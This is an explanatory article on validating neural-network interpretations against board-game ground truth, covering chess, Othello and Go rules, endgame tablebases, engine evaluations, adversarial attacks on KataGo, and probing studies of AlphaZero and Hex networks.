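# Board games with strong engines as ground truth for validating interpretations of neural networks

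## The games, the engines and the networks under study

Interpretability researchers try to explain what a neural network represents and computes between its input and output. An interpretation is one such explanatory claim, for example that a certain pattern of numbers inside a chess-playing network encodes a threat to the king. Researchers often test these claims on networks that play board games, chiefly chess, Othello and Go. The rules of a game determine the facts about a position, and game-playing programs called engines can evaluate the moves. In chess, engines play far better than any human.

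Such tests matter because an interpretation can look convincing and be wrong. In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon into an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis methods of the time found spots in its brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. Those methods made many comparisons without correcting for their number, and some matched by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the exercise on BERT, a language model, using random weights so that the model has learned nothing. The paper takes 300 sentences from film reviews and looks for a link between the model's internal numbers and whether each sentence is favourable. A plain correlation analysis and a small trained classifier both found one. Correcting for the number of comparisons removes these chance matches, but it is harder to rule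 out effects that are well above chance yet no larger than a random network would produce.

An explanation is plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it reflects what produced the output. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) takes this distinction from Jacovi and Goldberg and gives the example of a written description saying that a language model decided to soften bad news. The description is highly plausible but could still be unfaithful, so the paper calls for a check that can refute the explanation. *Position* (2026), which argues for studying how networks train, similarly holds that a real mechanism should predict behaviour on new kinds of input where the mechanism still applies but the shortcuts that might imitate it fail.

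*Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) points out that nobody has a list of the true features of a model trained on ordinary language, so researchers can't check an interpretation against one. For a model trained on chess games, at least the start of such a list exists. For example, "there is a knight on f3" is true or false of every position, and a few lines of code can determine which. *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021) had already recommended chess because the researcher knows the exact board state behind the text and how each move changes it.

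### Othello and chess

Othello is played on an 8×8 board with discs that are black on one side and white on the other. Under the World Othello Federation's *Official rules for the game Othello*, the game starts with two discs of each colour in the centre, and Black moves first. A player must place a disc so that one or more straight rows of opposing discs lie between it and another disc of the player's colour. The player then flips these opposing discs, which are said to be flanked. A player must pass if no move would flank a disc, and may not pass otherwise. The game ends when neither side can move, and the colour with more discs wins.

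Discs never move once placed, but they often change colour. In the federation's sample game, Black opens on c4, which flips the white disc on d4 to black. White answers on c3 and flips it back along the diagonal. The disc on d4 has now changed colour twice, although neither player has played on that square. Anyone with only the list of moves must replay the flips to know what the board looks like.

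Chess has more rules, which FIDE (2022), the international federation, sets out in its *Laws of Chess*. A square's name gives its column as a letter from a to h and its row as a number from 1 to 8. Rooks move along rows and columns, bishops along diagonals, and queens along both; none of them may pass over another piece. The king moves one square. Pawns move forward but capture diagonally, and a pawn that reaches the far end becomes a stronger piece, usually a queen. A king under attack is in check. If a player has no legal move, the game ends in checkmate if the king is in check and in stalemate, a draw, if it is not. Players may not expose their own king to attack, so a piece that shields the king from an attacker may be unable to leave the line of attack. Such a piece is pinned. A fork is an attack by one piece on two others at once, and a sacrifice gives up a piece for some later gain.

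In chess, the positions of the pieces do not fully determine which moves are legal. Castling, a joint move of king and rook, requires that neither has moved before, and *en passant*, a special pawn capture, is available only on the turn right after the opposing pawn advances two squares. Programs therefore store a little extra information with the board.

*Transformer Progress* (2024), by the volunteers who build the chess program Leela Chess Zero (Lc0), describes an attention head, a component that passes information between squares. The head appeared to pick out the opposing pieces that could move to a given square. But in one position it also picked out a knight on d4 for the square f6. A knight jumps to the nearest squares that do not share its row, column or diagonal, so from d4 it can reach f5 or f3 but not f6. Without this check against the rules, the first interpretation would have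 been easy to believe. The team's guess is that the head relies on a rule of thumb that usually agrees with the legal moves.

### Engines, search and ratings

An engine usually combines an evaluation, which gives a position a score, with a search that tries out future moves. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the 2016 version of Stockfish, the best-known chess engine, as an example of the classical design. Its programmers wrote functions for features such as material, mobility and king safety, and gave each a weight. The evaluation is the weighted sum v = φ(s)ᵀw, where φ(s) lists the feature values of position s and w lists the weights. Current versions of Stockfish use a small neural network for the evaluation, but interpretability researchers still use the old formulas as ready-made definitions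 of chess concepts.

Stockfish's documentation explains a simple form of the search, called minimax. The program goes through its own moves and the opponent's replies, scores the resulting positions, and picks the move that leaves it best off after the strongest reply. It then repeats this one half-move, or ply, deeper. The resulting line of best play for both sides is called the principal variation. A full search has to go nine plies deep to find a checkmate in five moves. The number of positions grows so fast with depth that real engines prune, or drop unpromising branches early. They also use extensions, which follow many important branches, such as those with checks, beyond the nominal depth.

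A neural network turns the position into numbers and transforms them through a fixed series of steps, called layers, to produce an output. The numbers in between are called activations. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) examines the AlphaZero chess network, in which each of the 20 main layers produces 16,384 activations, 256 for every square of the board. One run from input to output is called a single pass, and no outside program tries any moves during it.

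Game networks of this type have two outputs, a policy and a value. The policy gives each move a probability. It might give 60 percent to one capture and spread the rest over thirty other moves. The value is the predicted result, on a scale where 1 is a win, 0 is a draw and −1 is a loss.

The AlphaZero program combines its network with Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many lines from the current position. At each step, the search is weighted toward moves to which the policy gives high probability, that have led to good values so far, and that it has seldom visited. The program is then more likely to play moves that the search visited more often. In 2017 AlphaZero searched about 80,000 chess positions per second and Stockfish 70 million. AlphaZero made up for the difference by using its network to direct the search to promising lines.

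The search also supplies the training material. AlphaZero keeps playing against itself, and alongside the play gradient descent continually adjusts the network, on batches of positions drawn from many recent games, to reduce

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖².

Here z is the actual result, v is the predicted result, π is the search's move probabilities, p is the policy's move probabilities, and the last term keeps the weights θ small. The policy thus learns to approximate in one pass the probabilities that the search computed by trying out moves. Most of the interpretability work studies the network without the search. Papers that do not distinguish the two are easy to misread, because a strong move by the full program may be due entirely to the search.

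Elo ratings measure playing strength, and the difference between two ratings predicts the score of a match. With a 200-point difference, the stronger player wins roughly 75 percent of the time, according to *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024). Ratings run from about 500 for weak players to 3000 for the strongest humans, though the exact numbers vary with the pool of players. A rating has meaning only within its pool because each pool sets its own starting point, so a Lichess rating is hard to compare with one from an engine tournament.

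An engine's score for a position is an estimate, unlike facts that follow from the rules of the game. Engines give scores in pawns or centipawns (hundredths of a pawn). A score of +1.00 used to mean an advantage worth one pawn. Stockfish now ties the scale to results, so +1.00 means a 50 percent chance of winning against an equally strong opponent, and 0.00 means an almost certain draw. McGrath and colleagues used scores from Stockfish 8, which predates this change, so a pawn in their study is a different unit from a pawn in a recent one.

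### The networks

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go only by playing against itself, starting with random weights and the rules of each game. The input to its chess network represents the current position and the seven before it as 119 8×8 grids of numbers, always from the viewpoint of the side to move. The network outputs a policy and a value.

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source re-creation of AlphaZero and learns in the same way. Its earlier networks, like AlphaZero's, were convolutional. In each step a square exchanged information only with its neighbours, so information about a piece on h8 took at least seven steps to reach a1. The project has since moved to the transformer, the architecture behind language models, in which any two tokens can exchange information directly. Leela's tokens are the 64 squares of the board, whereas a language model's are pieces of text. *The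 Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) studies a version with 15 layers that, like AlphaZero, outputs a policy and a value. Researchers can often trace an activation in this network to a particular square.

Othello-GPT is a small language model that Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained on 20 million Othello games made of random legal moves. Its input is the sequence of squares played so far, one token each, and its output a probability for each of the 60 squares on which the next disc might go. It never receives the board, and since its vocabulary has no word for a pass, not even whose turn it is follows directly from the length of the list. (Li and colleagues give Black's opening moves as C5, D6, E3 and F4, where the federation has C4, D3, E6 and F5. The boards are mirror images.)

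Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT on random games, which contain no strategy, so the model could learn at most which moves are legal. It can therefore be tested against the rules of Othello, but not against an engine's choice of best move. They also trained a second version on championship games, in which the players were trying to win.

Chess-GPT applies the same idea to chess. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained it on 16 million human games from Lichess, written in standard notation ("1.e4 e5 2.Nf3"). It predicts each character from the ones before it. It too is given only the text of the moves, not the board, and it learns to imitate players of ordinary strength, including their mistakes.

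Maia-2 predicts the move a human would likely play and the likely result of the game from the current position and both players' rating bands. A blunder can be the correct prediction if players of that rating tend to make it. Tang and colleagues trained Maia-2 on 169 million Lichess games. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) presents a successor, Maia-3, which uses a transformer with one token per square and also takes earlier positions as input.

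A network's input affects which concepts are worth looking for in its activations. AlphaZero, Leela and Maia-2 receive the board, so finding a knight on f3 in their early activations would not be surprising. The more interesting concepts in these networks are ones that take some computation, such as a threat. Othello-GPT and Chess-GPT receive only the moves, so it is worth asking whether they represent the board at all.

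### Probes, interventions and sparse autoencoders

In this work, a concept is a function that assigns a value to each position. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a function that equals 1 if the side to move has both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop, and 0 otherwise.

A probe is a small model trained to predict a concept from a network's activations. Karvonen's probes for Chess-GPT multiply the 512 activations after one layer by a table of learned weights, then convert the sums into 13 probabilities for one square of the board, one for each type of piece in each colour and one for an empty square. The probe for c2 might give "white pawn" the highest probability, which the researcher can compare with the real board. This probe is linear because it only weights and adds the activations before the conversion to probabilities. Li and colleagues also used nonlinear probes, which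 have an extra layer. The added capacity lets a probe find information that a linear probe could miss, but it also lets the probe compute more of the concept itself instead of reading it from the activations.

If a probe succeeds, the activations encode the concept, but the network may not use it. To find out whether it does, researchers change the activations and watch the output. Suppose Chess-GPT is about to move its pawn from c2 to c3. Karvonen subtracts the probe's direction for "my pawn on c2" from the activations, leaving the text of the game unchanged. In symbols, x′ = x + αp, where x is the activations, p is the direction and α is a scaling factor, negative in this case. If the interpretation is right, the model should stop moving that pawn. It might even play its queen from d3 to c2, which is legal only if the pawn is gone.

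Probes and edits of this kind require the researcher to name the concept first. A sparse autoencoder starts from the activations. It is a second network that learns to rewrite them as a sum,

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b,

in which each d is a fixed direction, called a feature, each f says how strongly that feature is active, and b is a constant. Training rewards an accurate sum and penalises activity, so that for any one position most of the f are zero. One feature might be active whenever a knight stands on f3, another whenever a rook threatens a queen. The training uses no labels, and it falls to the researcher to work out afterwards what a feature stands for, if it stands for anything a chess player would recognise.

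## Choosing what to check against: rules, exact results, engine scores and concept formulas

A researcher who suspects that some activations in a chess network represent "White is winning" needs positions where it is already known whether White is winning. The rules are the most reliable source of such knowledge, followed by exact results, which a computer has worked out to the end of the game, and then a strong engine's evaluation after search. Formulas that programmers wrote to approximate concepts such as king safety are the least reliable. The later sources in this list cover more of what chess players talk about, but their answers are less certain.

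### The rules

In chess, the rules determine where the pieces are, which moves are legal, whether a king is in check and whether a piece is pinned. Free software can compute all of this in a fraction of a second. The results are wrong only if the code has a bug or lacks some information, such as whether a player may still castle.

The rules can also settle some claims about the future. White has a mate in two if some White move allows mate on the next move whatever Black replies, and a program can check this by trying every reply. Finding a long forced mate may require an engine, but nobody has to trust the engine once a program has checked all the replies.

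Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, checked language models' moves against both the rules and an engine. They asked the models for the best move in 1,500 positions. A third were common opening positions, a third came from ten random moves by each side, and a third had the kings and other pieces on random squares. As the positions became less familiar, the models played worse by Stockfish's scores and proposed more illegal moves. Pleiss and colleagues regard the illegal moves as their most robust evidence that the models fail to generalise, because the same rules decide legality in every position. This evidence is also preferable because an engine's evaluation might be less reliable for randomly scattered pieces than for an ordinary game, while a list of legal moves is equally reliable for both.

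### Exact results

An endgame tablebase gives the outcome of a chess position with few pieces, assuming neither side makes a mistake. A program builds it by working backwards from checkmates. Every move from a covered position leads to another covered position, so the table also shows which moves keep the best result. revoof's *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete* announced that Bojun Guo and Ronald de Man had finished tables for up to seven pieces, including kings, and that Lichess offered free online access to them. They cover 423,836,835,667,331 positions, according to a comment on the announcement.

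Each extra piece greatly increases the memory needed to generate a tablebase. Nordlandia (2026) asked about eight pieces in *Tablebase suggestion*, and de Man answered that the largest tables would need 37.2 terabytes of memory at one byte per position. He has also written a generator that works mostly from disk and needs 128 gigabytes of memory, but in *disk-based 8-piece TB generator* he does not expect eight-piece tables before the end of 2030. Chess starts with 32 pieces and has not been solved, so tablebases don't help with most of the crowded positions where king safety or a sacrifice matters.

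In *Othello is Solved*, Takizawa (2023) computed that perfect play from the starting position leads to a draw. This did not require checking all of the roughly 10⁵⁸ possible games. To show that Black can at least draw, it is enough to find one good move for Black at each turn and check every White reply, and the same holds with the colours reversed. Takizawa first used Edax, a strong Othello engine, to estimate the results of almost 3 million positions with 50 empty squares, then chose 2,587 whose estimates, if correct, would imply a draw from the start. All 2,587 estimates were correct. Proving this required solving about 1.5 billion positions with 36 empty squares, for which Edax searched about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ positions on a supercomputer.

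Takizawa's solution of Othello is a weak one. It gives the result of the starting position and a way for either side to secure it, but not the value of every position. The program never loses from the start, but it might fail to punish an opponent's blunder. Random games soon leave the lines that the proof covers, so a researcher who wanted the exact value of a position from such a game would have to solve it separately. The lack of exact values hardly matters for Othello-GPT, because it learned only from random games.

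Takizawa can't entirely rule out a hardware fault, though most of the computation ran on machines with error-correcting memory and the software is public. For interpretability, a more practical weakness is that "draw" is a coarse label. Nine men's morris is also solved, and *Calculating Ultra-Strong and Extended Solutions for Nine Men's Morris* (2014) describes a program for it that distinguishes between draws, because some are much harder to hold than others. When the program aimed for a kind of draw that was especially hard for its opponent to hold, the opponent almost always made a mistake and lost.

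The same problem arises with AlphaZero's value output, which predicts the results of games between imperfect players. A value of 0.3 in a position listed as a draw in the tablebase could be a good forecast, so the tablebase alone cannot show that the network has misjudged the position.

### Engine judgements

For most chess positions, an engine's evaluation after search is the best judgement available. An engine can rank the moves in any legal position, but deeper searches take more computation.

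Pleiss and colleagues measure a move by its centipawn loss,

ℓ = min(max(0, e_before − e_after), 1000),

where the two e's are Stockfish's evaluations before and after the move, from the viewpoint of the player who makes it. If a position is worth 80 centipawns before a move and 30 after it, the loss is 50, which they count as a noticeable mistake. An illegal move costs 1,000. They used Stockfish 17.1 at depth 30 and call the measure heuristic, though robust when averaged over many positions. Interpretability researchers often argue from a handful of positions, where averaging is no help. The formula also never gives a negative loss, so a move that is better than the engine thought scores no better than the engine's own choice. This is harmless for judging weak players. It is a drawback for anyone who wants to know whether a network has found something that the engine missed.

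Engine judgements change with the version and the search depth. In the 1990s a French chess magazine collected 11 positions that were exceptionally hard for engines at the time, and modern engines solve them almost instantly. Some positions remain hard because of how engines search. In one Soviet endgame study, the winning line gives up a bishop for no visible return, and engines often miss it because they tend to prune such moves early.

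Engine evaluations in Go have also been revised. KataGo is the strongest open-source Go program, and its makers publish books of its evaluations for openings on a small 9×9 board. The 2026 edition is about 70 percent larger than the previous one. According to *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update*, most lines previously evaluated as drawn still are, but some evaluations changed a lot.

A simple precaution is to repeat a measurement with more search. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) does this for a measure of tension on the board, which it derives from KataGo's predictions of who will own each point. KataGo's search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines before a move. The paper compares settings from 20 to 200 visits and finds nearly the same pattern at each, with slight fluctuations at the lowest. This check reveals only errors that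 disappear with more search, and KataGo turned out to have some that persist at every depth.

### Opponents trained to beat Go programs

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19×19, and try to control more of the board than the opponent. A connected group of stones is captured when the opponent fills the last empty point next to it.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. The adversary played repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could query KataGo's network for the move it would play in any position, but had no access to the weights. Its training used about 14 percent as much computation as KataGo's.

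An earlier adversary had won 99.9 percent of its games against KataGo playing without search by getting it to pass too soon, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Wang and colleagues blocked this by forbidding KataGo to pass while a pass could still change the result. They then repeated the training, and the new adversary learned to induce KataGo to build a ring-shaped group of stones, then surround and capture it. This adversary won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, a setting that Wang and colleagues estimate is much stronger than the best humans. At 10 million visits, which take more than an hour per move even on high-end home computers, the adversary still won 72 percent of 50 games.

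The adversary plays Go poorly enough that amateurs beat it, but it beats KataGo because KataGo badly misjudges the ring. In a typical game, KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning stayed above 99 percent for most of the game, and often reversed only one move before it lost the stones. One of the paper's authors, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90 percent of the time without computer help.

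Checking one Go engine against another may not expose the error. Without further training, the adversary also won 6.1 percent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. Human players have used the ring against several more.

From December 2022, KataGo's developer started a small share of its training games, at first 0.08 percent, from positions with such rings. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after more training it won again. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others. For one, in each of nine rounds, they trained KataGo to resist an attacker and then trained the attacker to beat it again. For the other, they trained a new Go program with a transformer in place of KataGo's convolutional network. The table gives the results of ring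 attacks by the adversaries trained for each case.

| Program under attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 10 million | 72% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo trained on ring positions, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% | Wang and colleagues |
| The same, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | Tseng and colleagues |
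| The same, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | Tseng and colleagues |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% | Tseng and colleagues |
| New program with a transformer | 65,536 | 78% | Tseng and colleagues |

The defences had some effect. The attacker that won 65 percent of games against the December 2023 network won only 27 percent when KataGo had 65,536 visits, according to *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research group FAR.AI. Another attacker won 81 percent of games against the nine-round version at 512 visits but just 4 percent at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one fixed attack took few resources, but no defence generalised to the next attack, even when the new ring differed from the old one in ways that a human player would find trivial. One new attack, which did not use a ring, led KataGo to give away two stones for no reason and won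 91 percent of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits.

The transformer experiment also tested an explanation of the error. KataGo's developer had suggested that a convolutional network, which passes information between neighbouring points, learns a local rule for whether a group is safe, and that this rule fails on large groups. But the transformer failed too. Tseng and colleagues now suspect that self-play training is the cause, because the program only plays an opponent with the same blind spots, though they don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better.

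These are worst cases that someone trained a program to find, and both groups attacked only Go programs. Wang and colleagues allow that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. In ordinary play, KataGo is far ahead of humans. Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human player, won a three-game series against it in July 2026 (PC Gamer, *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*), but he had a two-stone head start in each game, worth about 17 points. He also had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move (羊城晚报, *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！*, 2026). Even a perfect player might lose from 17 points behind, so the result is weak evidence that KataGo misjudged anything.

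The ring attacks matter to a researcher who uses an engine as a reference mainly because the errors occur in unusual positions. Constructing such positions often helps to tell two candidate interpretations apart, but they are also the positions on which an engine has had the least training. Takizawa noticed something similar in Othello. Edax took surprisingly long to solve some lopsided positions, and Takizawa suspects that its quick estimates contain large systematic errors for positions that rarely occur in real games.

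### Concept formulas

Stockfish 8 contains a formula for king safety, a concept that neither the rules nor a tablebase defines. The formula adds up points for things like the pawns sheltering the king and the enemy pieces attacking the squares around it. It scores any position almost instantly and without search. McGrath and colleagues describe the concepts in engines as simplified versions of human ones.

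Stockfish's king safety formula defines its own score exactly, but it is a mistake to treat that score as the concept a chess player has in mind. Programmers kept the terms that helped the engine win games, and a grandmaster might call a king safe when the formula does not. If a probe reproduces the score from a network's activations, the activations contain information about the formula, but this does not establish whether the network represents king safety in the wider sense.

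The simplest formula is a material count, which can differ sharply from the exact result even in a small position. Suppose White has a king on a6 and a pawn on a5, and Black has only a king, on a8. The count puts White a pawn ahead, but the position is a draw whichever side is to move. If it is White's turn, the only legal moves are Kb5 and Kb6, because the king blocks its own pawn and may not step next to Black's king. After Kb6, Black must play Kb8. If White then plays a6, Black returns to a8, and a7 is stalemate because Black has no legal move and is not in check. White can delay this with king moves but cannot force Black's king out of the pawn's path.

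Searching deeper may not correct the count. White can move the king back and forth for a long time without losing the pawn, so a plain search that counts material at the end of each line would still show a one-pawn advantage. Real engines handle an ending this simple correctly because they have better evaluations.

Suppose a probe on a chess network outputs "one pawn ahead" for this position. The output is right if the concept is material, but wrong if the concept is the result under perfect play. To test whether a network represents material, the correct reference is therefore the material count rather than the tablebase, even though the tablebase is exact. A researcher has to decide what the label means before looking for the most reliable reference that matches it.

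### From the position to the network

Even a perfect reference gives information only about the game. The argument from there to a claim about a network runs as follows.

1. A reference fixes what is true of a position. Whether the knight on f3 is pinned does not depend on any network.
2. An interpretation is a claim about a network, for example that a certain direction in its activations encodes such pins.
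3. Suppose the direction is active when there is a pin and inactive when there is none, including in positions where a rival label such as "attacked knight" would give a different answer. Then "pin" is a good label for when the direction is active.
4. The network may still make no use of the direction. If the researcher found it with a probe, the probe may also have worked out the pin for itself from the positions of the pieces.
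5. The label therefore needs further tests, to show that the network encodes the pin and that it uses it.

On the fourth step, McGrath and colleagues write that their probes can measure only a correlation between human concepts and AlphaZero's activations, not causation.

Disagreement between an interpretation and the reference is harder to explain than agreement, because the interpretation may be wrong, the network may have misjudged the position, or the reference may be wrong. An error in the reference is very unlikely when the reference is the rules of the game, but it remains possible with an engine. When AlphaZero and Stockfish evaluate a position differently, it therefore takes more evidence to tell which is mistaken.

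Agreement can also mislead if the reference and the network make the same mistakes. Suppose someone uses KataGo's own search to label groups of stones as safe or unsafe, then trains a probe on KataGo's activations. In many ring positions, the search and the probe would both label a group safe, and the group would then be captured. The probe's direction might encode which groups KataGo treats as safe, but it would not encode which groups are safe. Ring positions are useful because they separate these two claims. Wang and colleagues compared two positions that differ by one stone, with a closed ring in only one of them. KataGo's activations were fairly similar in layer 25, but a few channels differed sharply in layer 26. Training on ring positions changed the same channels, which suggests they are connected to the error.

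A faithful interpretation must account for a network's mistakes as well as its successes. Sandmann and colleagues found chess puzzles in which Leela's middle layers favour the winning move but its final output is a different move. An engine can establish which move wins, but only the activations can show that the network had found it. Leela with search is a flawed reference for Leela's network because the network's policy learned to imitate that kind of search, so the two should agree to some extent even if the interpretation is wrong.

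Much of the work needs only the rules of the game, which are enough to check whether Othello-GPT represents the board, whether its moves are legal after an edit to its activations, or whether a sparse feature stands for a knight on f3. Superhuman play adds nothing to these checks, since any correct implementation of the rules gives the same answers. A strong engine is needed for claims about quality, such as whether a sacrifice in a crowded position is sound, whether a concept without a human name improves play, or whether a written explanation is right that White stands better. For these claims, it makes sense to report the engine's version and search depth, repeat the check with more search and with an unrelated engine, and include some positions with a forced mate or at most seven pieces, where an exact answer is available.

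## Testing whether a network encodes a known concept

After choosing a reference, a researcher checks whether the network's activations contain the concept. McGrath and colleagues did this for well over a hundred chess concepts in AlphaZero, in a 2021 preprint and a revised version that PNAS published in 2022. AlphaZero learned without human games or labels such as "pinned pawn", so its activations might have been unrelated to the concepts that human players use.

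### From a concept to a score

McGrath and colleagues used the terms of Stockfish 8's evaluation function as their concepts, such as material, mobility, threats and king safety, along with its total score. They also wrote 116 functions, mostly for simpler features such as forks and pins. Most of the Stockfish terms are differences, such as White's threats minus Black's. The total score is the function's evaluation of the current position, without any search.

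The positions came from 100,000 human games in the ChessBase archive. McGrath and colleagues removed duplicates by comparing each position's FEN, a one-line text record of the board. Common opening positions occur in thousands of games, and if copies appeared in both the training and test data, a probe could score well by memorising them. For concepts with continuous values, they trained each probe on 100,000 positions, tuned it on another 30,000 and tested it on 30,000 more. For yes-or-no concepts, they used equal numbers of positive and negative examples, so that a probe that always answers "no" is right only half the time. After this balancing, the smallest training set for any concept had 50,363 positions.

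Using a fixed set of human games means that every version of AlphaZero is tested on the same positions. If the positions came from AlphaZero's own games, a probe's score could change simply because AlphaZero plays differently as it learns and later versions reach different positions.

McGrath and colleagues ran the network on these positions and recorded the activations after each main layer. They did the same with copies of the network saved at many points during its training, which lasted a million steps. (Each step adjusts the weights once, using 4,096 positions.) For every combination of concept, layer and training step, they fitted a separate probe ĉ = w·z + b, where z is the list of activations, by minimising

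(1/N) Σₙ (w·zₙ + b − cₙ)² + λ(‖w‖₁ + |b|).

The first part is the average squared difference between the probe's prediction and the concept's true value cₙ. The second part is a penalty based on ‖w‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of the weights. The penalty makes the probe sparse, which means that most weights are exactly zero and the probe uses only a small part of the activations. Without the penalty, a probe with 16,384 activations to choose from could easily fit accidental patterns. McGrath and colleagues also wanted a simple probe so that it would have little ability to compute a concept itself. For yes-or-no concepts, the probe converts w·z + b into a probability.

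The score for a continuous concept is

r² = 1 − Σₘ (cₘ − ĉₘ)² / Σₘ (cₘ − c̄)²,

where the sums run over the test positions and c̄ is the concept's average value there. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0. At r² = 0.75, the squared errors add up to a quarter of those from predicting the average, which means that the typical error is still half as large as the typical spread of the values. For yes-or-no concepts, the score is twice the accuracy minus one, so 90 percent correct answers give 0.8.

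### Controls

A probe may score high in layer 10 mostly because the concept can already be read from the input, rather than because of what AlphaZero learned. To check for this, McGrath and colleagues also trained probes on the input itself. A probe for the number of White's pieces, for example, scores high there and in every later layer.

Another possibility is that a probe with so many activations available can predict anything. To test this, McGrath and colleagues replaced the concept with a random number for each position. They report that the score for these random targets was zero in every layer and at every stage of training.

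The remaining control is a network with random weights, such as AlphaZero before its first training step. Even random layers mix the input into a larger set of numbers, some of which may happen to make a concept easier for a linear probe to read. For many concepts, the probe scored low on both the input and the untrained network, so any later rise in the score must come from training.

No layer can add information about the position, because the activations are computed from the input alone. McGrath and colleagues compare this to an encrypted image, which contains as much information as the original but is much harder to understand. A higher score in a later layer means the network has put the information into a form that a simple probe can read.

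### What the probes found in AlphaZero

Stockfish 8's total score was surprisingly easy to predict, with r² above 0.75 from about layer 10 onward in the trained network. Early in training, r² was very low. It began to rise substantially after step 16,000, had passed 0.75 by step 64,000 and levelled off around step 128,000. Many other concepts began to emerge around step 32,000. A second training run from different random weights gave similar results.

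Two other kinds of evidence support this timing. McGrath and colleagues fitted a weighted sum of Stockfish's terms to AlphaZero's value output. Material was important early in training, while king safety, threats and mobility gained substantial weight only from about step 32,000. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author of the paper, also compared versions of AlphaZero by studying games between them before he saw the other results. He thought the version from step 16,000 evaluated material only crudely. That version lost all 100 games against the one from step 32,000. In his view, the main improvement between steps 32,000 and 64,000 was in king safety.

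The layers in which a concept appears can also hint at how the network computes it. Scores for whether the opponent's queen can be captured rise gradually over the first layers, which is consistent with a convolutional network needing several layers to connect a bishop with a queen across the board. The score for whether the opponent threatens mate in one rises throughout the network. McGrath and colleagues take this to suggest that the network takes account of at least one future move, but a probe for a threat on the current board is a weak test of look-ahead.

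In well-trained networks, the scores for Stockfish's threats, material and imbalance terms peak in an early layer and then fall, in some cases sharply. (Imbalance gives a bonus for certain combinations of pieces, such as two bishops.) McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network either uses the information and then discards it, or continues to encode it in a form that a linear probe can't recover. For imbalance, the first explanation seems plausible, as the term has almost no weight in predicting AlphaZero's value output. A researcher who probed only the last layer would have missed these concepts. A few others, mostly to do with pawns, scored near zero everywhere.

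### Twelve positions with a queen to capture

McGrath and colleagues also examined the largest errors made by the probe for Stockfish's total score. For layer 10 of the fully trained network, they computed the probe's squared error (c − ĉ)² on each of the 30,000 test positions and looked at those above the 99.95th percentile, about 15 positions. In 12 of them, the probe's prediction was better for White than Stockfish's score, and in all 12 Black's queen could be taken.

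The researchers tried this combination of concept, layer and training step first, and they did not adjust the cutoff. The positions also had similar activations in AlphaZero, which would be surprising if the errors were random.

The proposed explanation is that the two programs search differently. Suppose Black's queen has just captured White's, and White can recapture. Stockfish's formula counts the pieces on the board, so it scores the position as though White were a queen down. This does no harm in play, because Stockfish searches to the end of the exchange before using the formula. AlphaZero's search may stop in the middle of the exchange and use the network's value for that position, so the network needs to account for the recapture. If its activations reflect the recapture, a probe on them would predict a better score for White than the formula gives.

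According to the preprint, White could often take the queen without any exchange, whereas the PNAS version describes the captures as part of exchanges. The explanation fits both descriptions, because the formula would also give White too low a score if Black had left a queen undefended.

These are technically errors of the probe, because its task was to reproduce Stockfish's formula. But a badly fitted probe would be unlikely to produce 12 large errors with the same cause. There is also little reason to think the network is wrong, since a higher score for White is usually right when White can win a queen or win one back. A short search would show whether it is right in each position.

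The formula is a flawed reference only if the researcher wanted to know which side has the better position. In that case, it would be better to use Stockfish's score after a search, or to leave out positions with a pending capture.

The explanation is still a hypothesis. The errors come from a probe on layer 10, so they do not show that AlphaZero's final value was also better for White in these positions, though this would be easy to check. If the explanation is right, the probe should also make smaller errors of the same kind when a rook or a knight is about to be recaptured. McGrath and colleagues think this case is probably exceptional and expect that many large errors are just failures of the probe.

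### Hex: comparing probes with play

In Hex, two players take turns filling hexagonal cells, and each tries to build a chain between their own two sides of the board. Pieces are never moved or captured. Players learn useful shapes, the simplest of which is the bridge, two pieces that can be connected through either of two empty cells. If the opponent fills one, the player fills the other.

In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) studied nine such concepts in an AlphaZero-style program for a 9×9 board. They generated 2,500 boards per concept instead of taking them from games. In boards without the concept, the pieces that would have formed its shape were scattered at random. The number of pieces stayed the same, so a probe could not succeed by counting them.

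Their control was stricter than using an untrained network. They rearranged the cells of every board in the same way, which keeps all the information but destroys the shapes, and trained a second probe on the network's activations for these boards. They define selectivity as the difference in accuracy between the two probes. Probes easily detected ladders, which are sequences of forced moves along an edge, but selectivity was low, perhaps because there are few ways to arrange pieces along an edge.

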